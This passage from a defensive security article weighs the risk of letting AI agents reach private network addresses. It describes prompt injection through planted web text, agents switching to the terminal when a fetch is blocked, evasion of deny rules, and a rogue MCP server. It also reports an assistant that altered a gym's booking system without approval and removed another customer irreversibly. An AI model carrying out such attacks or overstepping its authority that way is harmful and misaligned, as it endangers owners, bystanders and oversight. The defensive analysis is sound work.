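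An outgoing proxy can let the agent reach an internal wiki, for example, and block everything else on the private network. But with HTTPS traffic, the proxy can normally read only the host name, so it can't tell a request to read a page from a request to delete one unless it decrypts the traffic. Decryption gives the proxy access to everything the agent sends, including passwords.

Adding passwords to local services takes less work, and it means that an agent needs more than a connection to use them. If TicketOracle's administrative interface had required a login, the assistant's fetch tool would have received only a login page. A password would also restrict access to Nora's storage box, and setting one takes a few minutes.

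A password doesn't protect a site if the agent's browser is already logged in to it. OpenClaw recommends giving the agent its own browser profile, separate from its owner's everyday profile, with the password manager and synchronisation turned off. If the agent needs a wiki, the operator can give it an account that can read the relevant pages but not edit them. The wiki then enforces that limit whether the request comes from the browser, the terminal or an MCP server. An injected instruction can still make the agent read those pages, so the account should cover only what the agent's job requires.

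## Which deployments should keep private access off?

An operator can compare what private access is worth in a year with what attacks through it are likely to cost. A simple estimate of the cost is

expected yearly loss = *n* × *q* × *p* × *r* × *d*

where

- *n* is the number of pages the agent reads in a year,
- *q* is the share of those pages with planted text that sends agents to private addresses,
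- *p* is the chance that the model obeys the text,
- *r* is the chance that something worth attacking responds,
- *d* is the damage if it does.

Most of these numbers are guesses. Multiplying them is still useful, because it shows which guesses could change the decision.

### A home user

Suppose Nora's agent reads 10,000 pages a year, about 27 a day, and one page in 100,000 contains instructions that could trigger an attack. The model follows them 5% of the time, a vulnerable device responds 30% of the time, and a successful attack causes €2,000 in damage. These figures are all invented.

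10,000 × 0.00001 × 0.05 × 0.3 × €2,000 = €3 a year

On these numbers, the agent would read a dangerous page about once in ten years, and Nora would suffer a loss about once in 670 years. If private access is worth €100 a year to her, that benefit exceeds her expected loss. The two would be equal only if about one page in 3,000 were dangerous.

*q* is the least certain input, and nobody seems to have measured it. A count of all pages with planted text would overstate it, because text that tells agents to praise a product doesn't send them to a storage box. The share also depends on what an agent reads, since recipe comments and product reviews contain far more text from strangers than a software company's manual does.

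Nora could get a rough upper limit on *q* from her own history. If she had saved 10,000 pages and a careful search found no such text, the method used earlier for model refusals would put *q* below about 1 in 3,300, at 95% confidence. That is only just better than her break-even point. The limit holds only if her search can find hidden text and attackers don't become more active next year.

The choice of model makes only a limited difference here. On TicketOracle, models ranged from obeying the planted review in none of ten trials to obeying it in all ten, but even a model that always obeyed would raise Nora's expected loss only to €60.

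Using a single *r* and *d* for all devices can hide one very dangerous device, so it is better to multiply them for each device and add the results. In Nora's example, *r* × *d* = €600. Suppose she also has a space heater on a smart plug without a password, and an attack has a 1% chance of causing a fire that costs €300,000. The heater adds €3,000 to the €600, which raises her expected loss from €3 to €18 a year. That average is misleading if she couldn't afford the fire. She should keep the agent away from any device whose worst outcome would ruin her, however unlikely that outcome is.

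The value of access needs the same care, because Nora can also open only part of the network. If she allows only lists.home, she might get €95 of the €100 at almost no risk. Opening the rest would then add only €5, and that step would break even at about one bad page in 60,000, which is uncomfortably close to her guess of one in 100,000.

### A public-facing gateway

When an attacker can message the agent directly, *q* drops out of the estimate and *n* becomes the number of attempts. Suppose that *p* × *r* is 0.025 for each attempt, which is again an invented figure. The chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is

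1 − 0.975^20 ≈ 40%

One person could make 20 attempts in an afternoon. With 100 attempts, the chance rises to 92%. To keep it below 1% for 20 attempts, the operator would have to cut *p* × *r* fiftyfold, to about 0.0005. The operator can limit how many messages each account sends, but an attacker may be able to open more accounts.

Real attempts aren't independent, so 40% is only a rough figure. Trying again won't change whether the network has an unprotected database. If *p* is 0.05 and there is a 50% chance that such a database exists, the figure falls to 32%. Similar prompts also tend to get similar answers. If the model either always obeyed the attacker or never did, 20 attempts would have the same 2.5% chance of success as one.

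Attackers can also learn from refusals, which raises their chance of success. VentureBeat reported a 17.8% success rate for single attempts against Claude Opus 4.6, and the measured rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. That is a large increase, but much smaller than it would be if attempts were independent, since just ten would then succeed at least once in 86% of cases.

Operators can reduce *r* more reliably than *p*. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian regard system prompt instructions as a guardrail and warn against using them as the main security boundary. They also found that most of the checks in Guardrails AI, a library of ready-made checks for language model applications, didn't fit the attacks they describe. The exception was a check for database queries. Turning private access off brings *r* close to zero for every tool the block covers, whatever the model does.

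### The argument from a trusted operator

Many personal agents have a single user, who owns the machine and has already given the agent a terminal. Some developers argue that blocking private addresses does little for this user, because the agent can already reach the whole network through the terminal, and that the block mostly interferes with the user's work. OpenClaw made a similar argument when it allowed private addresses by default in February, and Nous Research makes one to defend what Hermes Agent's local browser can open.

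This reasoning works well for some features, such as hooks in Hermes Agent. Hooks are small programs that the agent runs automatically if someone puts them in a particular folder. It doesn't ask for approval because anyone who can write to that folder can already run code as the operator in other ways, so a prompt would add little protection against them.

A web page's author, by contrast, can't type into the terminal or change files, and needs the agent to do it for him. Opponents of open access therefore reply that the operator is trusted but the pages are not. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) similarly advises that a language model should have no more privileges than the parties interacting with it, according to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*. If those parties include people who write web pages, an agent shouldn't have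 private access while it reads strangers' text.

An attacker may be choosing the address, as the reply says, but a block on the fetch tool might not stop him. He can tell the agent to fetch the same address with a terminal command. If the fetch tool returns an error, the model may even try the terminal without further prompting, because it treats the request as part of its task.

How much the block helps therefore depends on how often the model switches tools. Suppose a model follows 5 of 100 planted requests to open a private page and, when the fetch tool blocks it, uses the terminal instead in 3 of those 5 cases. The block then prevents 2 of the 5 attacks. These numbers are invented too, and TicketOracle has no real ones because its assistant had only one tool.

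Redirects are a better argument for the block. If a public page redirects the fetch tool to the router, the tool sends the request without the model having to obey any instruction, so *p* for that request is effectively 1. The attack doesn't use the terminal, so the operator's trust in it is irrelevant. The block also helps more if the terminal runs somewhere that can't reach the private network.

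OpenClaw's security records also count against the argument that a single trusted operator doesn't need the browser's address check. GitLab's *OpenClaw has Browser SSRF Policy Bypass via Interaction-Triggered Navigation* (2026) describes OpenClaw as a "user-controlled local assistant", with no assumption that several customers share it. It still rates a bypass of the check as medium severity, 6.2 out of 10. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in version 2026.4.8, when its default still allowed private addresses, so the flaw mattered mainly to operators who had chosen a stricter setting. If the check were useless to a single trusted operator, there would have been little reason to treat the bypass as a vulnerability.

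An open terminal is a poor reason to open the browser as well. An operator with nothing valuable on the network can leave both open. Anyone else should restrict the terminal with a network rule and keep the block on the web tools, which has little downside once the needed hosts are listed.

Operators who can't add a network rule can use a weaker measure in Hermes Agent: deny rules, such as one that blocks any terminal command containing "192.168.". These apply even when the operator has switched off approval prompts. But Nous Research warns that the rules don't look inside scripts or work out an address that a command assembles as it runs. A deny rule would stop a misled model that writes the address plainly, but an attacker who knows about the rule can get around it.

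### Eight deployments

In the table, "off" means none of the agent's tools, including the terminal, can reach private addresses. "Listed hosts" means the agent can reach only the private hosts its job requires.

| Deployment | Who can put text before the agent | What it can reach | Advised setting and reason | What would change the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public-facing gateway | Anyone | The server's own services and its network | Off, because strangers can keep trying | Restricting it to approved people makes it a shared chat bot |
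| Shared chat bot | Its members, and authors of anything they forward or ask it to read | The host's network, including things some members may not see | Off, because one member could use another's access | Listed hosts if every member may already use them |
| Cloud machine with credentials | Its users and the authors of pages it reads | Internal databases and the metadata service | Off, because stolen credentials can expose the cloud account | Listed hosts if the machine has no role or a nearly powerless one; metadata stays blocked |
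| Office laptop | Authors of web pages, emails, tickets and shared documents | Wiki, build server, colleagues' files | Listed hosts with the employer's approval, because most office jobs need only a few | Off if nobody has approved it or the hosts allow changes without a login |
| Build server | Anyone who can submit code, report a bug or publish a package it uses | Source code, passwords and systems that release software | Off, because a successful attack can reach customers through the software | Listed hosts for jobs that hold no secrets and run on a temporary machine |
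| Coding agent that needs localhost | Authors of documentation, packages and bug reports | The unfinished site and other services on the machine | Listed hosts, with only localhost on the list, because testing requires it | Off if real customer data or Docker's controls are on the same loopback address |
| Home server | Authors of pages, and anyone in the household who uses the agent | Storage, cameras, smart plugs and the router | Listed hosts, because a few devices provide most of the value | On may be reasonable for someone who lives alone, has backups and uses passwords throughout |
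| Isolated lab | The researcher and the authors of test material | Disposable machines | On, because there is nothing worth protecting | Off if someone adds real data, real credentials or a route to another network |

The first two rows differ in who may send messages. Hermes Agent refuses messages from unknown people by default. On most chat services, it replies to them with a pairing code, and they get access only if the operator approves that code on the command line. Approval lasts until the operator revokes it. Requiring approval keeps strangers from typing attacks into the chat, but a member can still forward a stranger's text without noticing that it contains an attack.

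A shared bot is also a risk without an attacker, because if it can read the owner's storage box, any member can ask it for the owner's files. Applied here, the NCSC's advice on privileges means the bot should be able to reach only what the person asking could reach. That requires a separate login for each member, which many home setups don't have.

The office laptop is the hardest case, because work often requires internal sites and emails bring in a lot of outside text. Nous Research's *Running Hermes on a Personal or Work Machine* recommends extra precautions when a machine holds employer data, production credentials or other people's files, including approving every flagged command by hand and running commands in a Docker container or on another machine. When the terminal runs in a container, Hermes Agent's local browser also stops opening private addresses, so using a container closes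 two routes from the laptop.

The container may leave a third open, because Docker containers can normally reach the office network. Hermes Agent also skips its checks for dangerous commands inside containers, on the grounds that a destructive command there can't harm the host. But such a command could still delete something on the build server. An operator who follows the advice should add a rule limiting which machines the container can contact.

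Some of Hermes Agent's other protections reduce *d*, but unevenly. It removes text that looks like a password or an access key from a tool's output before the model reads it. That may protect a password pasted into the wiki, but not a customer's home address. The operator can also have it save copies of a project's files before destructive operations, which helps in recovering from a bad edit on the laptop but not from a record deleted on another machine.

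A build server often runs without anyone watching. In such sessions, Hermes Agent refuses commands it classes as dangerous by default, since nobody is there to approve them. That doesn't stop plain requests to private addresses, so blocking those depends mostly on the network rule.

For the coding agent, what is on the machine matters more than the number of hosts, because access to localhost lets the agent reach every service running there. Moving the agent, the site and a test database into a separate container or virtual machine gives the developer the same convenience and puts much less at risk.

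### What the official guidance recommends

The NCSC doubts that anyone can eliminate prompt injection. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* contrasts prompt injection with ordinary confused deputy flaws, which developers can fix. The paper calls language models "inherently confusable" and says they may be a bad fit for a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk. In the formula, an operator should therefore never set *p* to zero, even after perfect test results. The technology news site SecurityBrief UK reports that, because the risk remains, the NCSC tells organisations to limit the effects of a successful attack, partly by controlling which internal systems an AI component can access.

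In May 2026, six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, including the Australian Signals Directorate, jointly published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It tells organisations never to give agents "broad or unrestricted access" and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. It contains no rule about private addresses, but a general switch that opens the whole office network would clearly conflict with it.

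The agencies are also stricter than the table. An agent that reads an internal wiki full of customer records is doing a sensitive task, even if the wiki is the only host on its list. An organisation that followed the advice literally would give the agent a copy of the wiki without those records, which is the safer choice. If nobody has time to prepare the copy, a read-only account on selected pages seems a reasonable compromise, though the agencies might not accept it.

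The agencies want a person to review or approve actions where mistakes could have serious consequences, including network egress (outgoing traffic) and deleting critical records. Approving each of the 27 pages that Nora's agent reads in a day would be impractical, so asking for approval the first time the agent contacts each private host seems a sensible interpretation of the advice.

The agencies also say that agents must not be able to change their own privileges. Hermes Agent doesn't fully meet this standard, because its file-writing tools may change `config.yaml`, the file that contains `allow_private_urls`. An operator can prevent this by making the file read-only for the account the agent runs under.

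In one of the agencies' hypothetical scenarios, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and checks the permissions only at installation. An attacker later takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent performed every action. The scenario shows why an operator should repeat the estimate when the agent gets a new tool, even if the private access setting hasn't changed.

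OWASP (2025), a non-profit known for its lists of common security risks, published a top ten for AI agents. The first three entries are goal hijacking, tool misuse, and identity and privilege abuse. An attack through a recipe comment involves the first two, and also the third if the agent's browser is logged in to the target. OWASP's categories are more useful for checking that an estimate hasn't missed a type of attack than for choosing between "off" and "listed hosts" on a particular machine.

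The Model Context Protocol project comes closer to a rule about private addresses. When an agent connects to an MCP server that requires a login, the server can supply the web addresses for logging in. A malicious server can instead supply the address of the cloud metadata service or a home router. The project's *Security Best Practices* says that the connecting software "SHOULD" block private and reserved ranges, with an exception for loopback addresses during development. In technical standards, "SHOULD" allows exceptions for good reasons, unlike "MUST". The project uses "MUST" only for a looser requirement that software running on a server consider these attacks and take suitable precautions.

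This is close to the table's advice for coding agents, but it covers only addresses connected with logging in, not every page an agent opens. Like Docker's list, the project's list of ranges omits the shared range. The project advises against writing address checks by hand.

Syed (2026), who found the flaws in Google's and JPMorgan's MCP servers, proposes a broader rule in *MCP Security Considerations*: MCP servers must treat everything a model passes to their tools as untrusted, including web addresses. That would cover the recipe comment. But the document is an individual draft, not an adopted standard, and it was due to expire on 3 December 2026.

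Approving an MCP server once may not be enough. NSA's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warns that a trusted server can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without asking the user again. It describes a demonstration in which a malicious server showed harmless instructions when the user installed it and switched to malicious ones after its second use. The server then got the agent to reveal WhatsApp messages through another, legitimate server. A list of permitted hosts would not have prevented this, since the agent was allowed to use both servers. An operator who lets an MCP server reach private hosts should pin its version and test each new version before updating.

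### When other people share the network

Suppose Nora has two flatmates and all three keep their documents on the storage box. If the damage is divided equally, her flatmates bear €2 of the €3 expected loss each year, while she gets the whole €100. Although €2 is trivial as an average, her flatmates face a small chance that a stranger gets their tax returns because of a setting they have never heard of.

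She could explain what the agent can reach and let them object. It may be easier to list only devices that are hers alone, leaving out the router and the shared storage, because she would then have much less to ask them about. Visitors who use the Wi-Fi for an evening can't realistically give informed consent, but she can put them on the guest network, where her agent normally can't reach their devices.

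An AI agent can also harm people other than its user when no attacker is involved. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) discussed an ABC News report about an AI assistant that someone used to book gym classes. The assistant changed the booking system without approval so that it could reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the removal.

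If Nora asks an agent on her network to free up space on the storage box, it might delete a flatmate's photos. The formula leaves out such losses because it covers only attacks. An operator whose agent can change things should add a separate estimate of the losses from its mistakes, or give it a read-only account.

The Australian Signals Directorate and the other agencies tell organisations to state in their policies who is accountable for an agent and who owns its risks. The risk owner should estimate *d* separately for each group that could suffer, because a company that counts only its own losses will underestimate the damage. If an agent leaks a customer database, the company pays for the investigation and new passwords, but a customer whose home address reaches a violent former partner may suffer far more and never receive compensation. If nobody in the organisation has the authority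 to accept the risk for all of these groups, private access should stay off.
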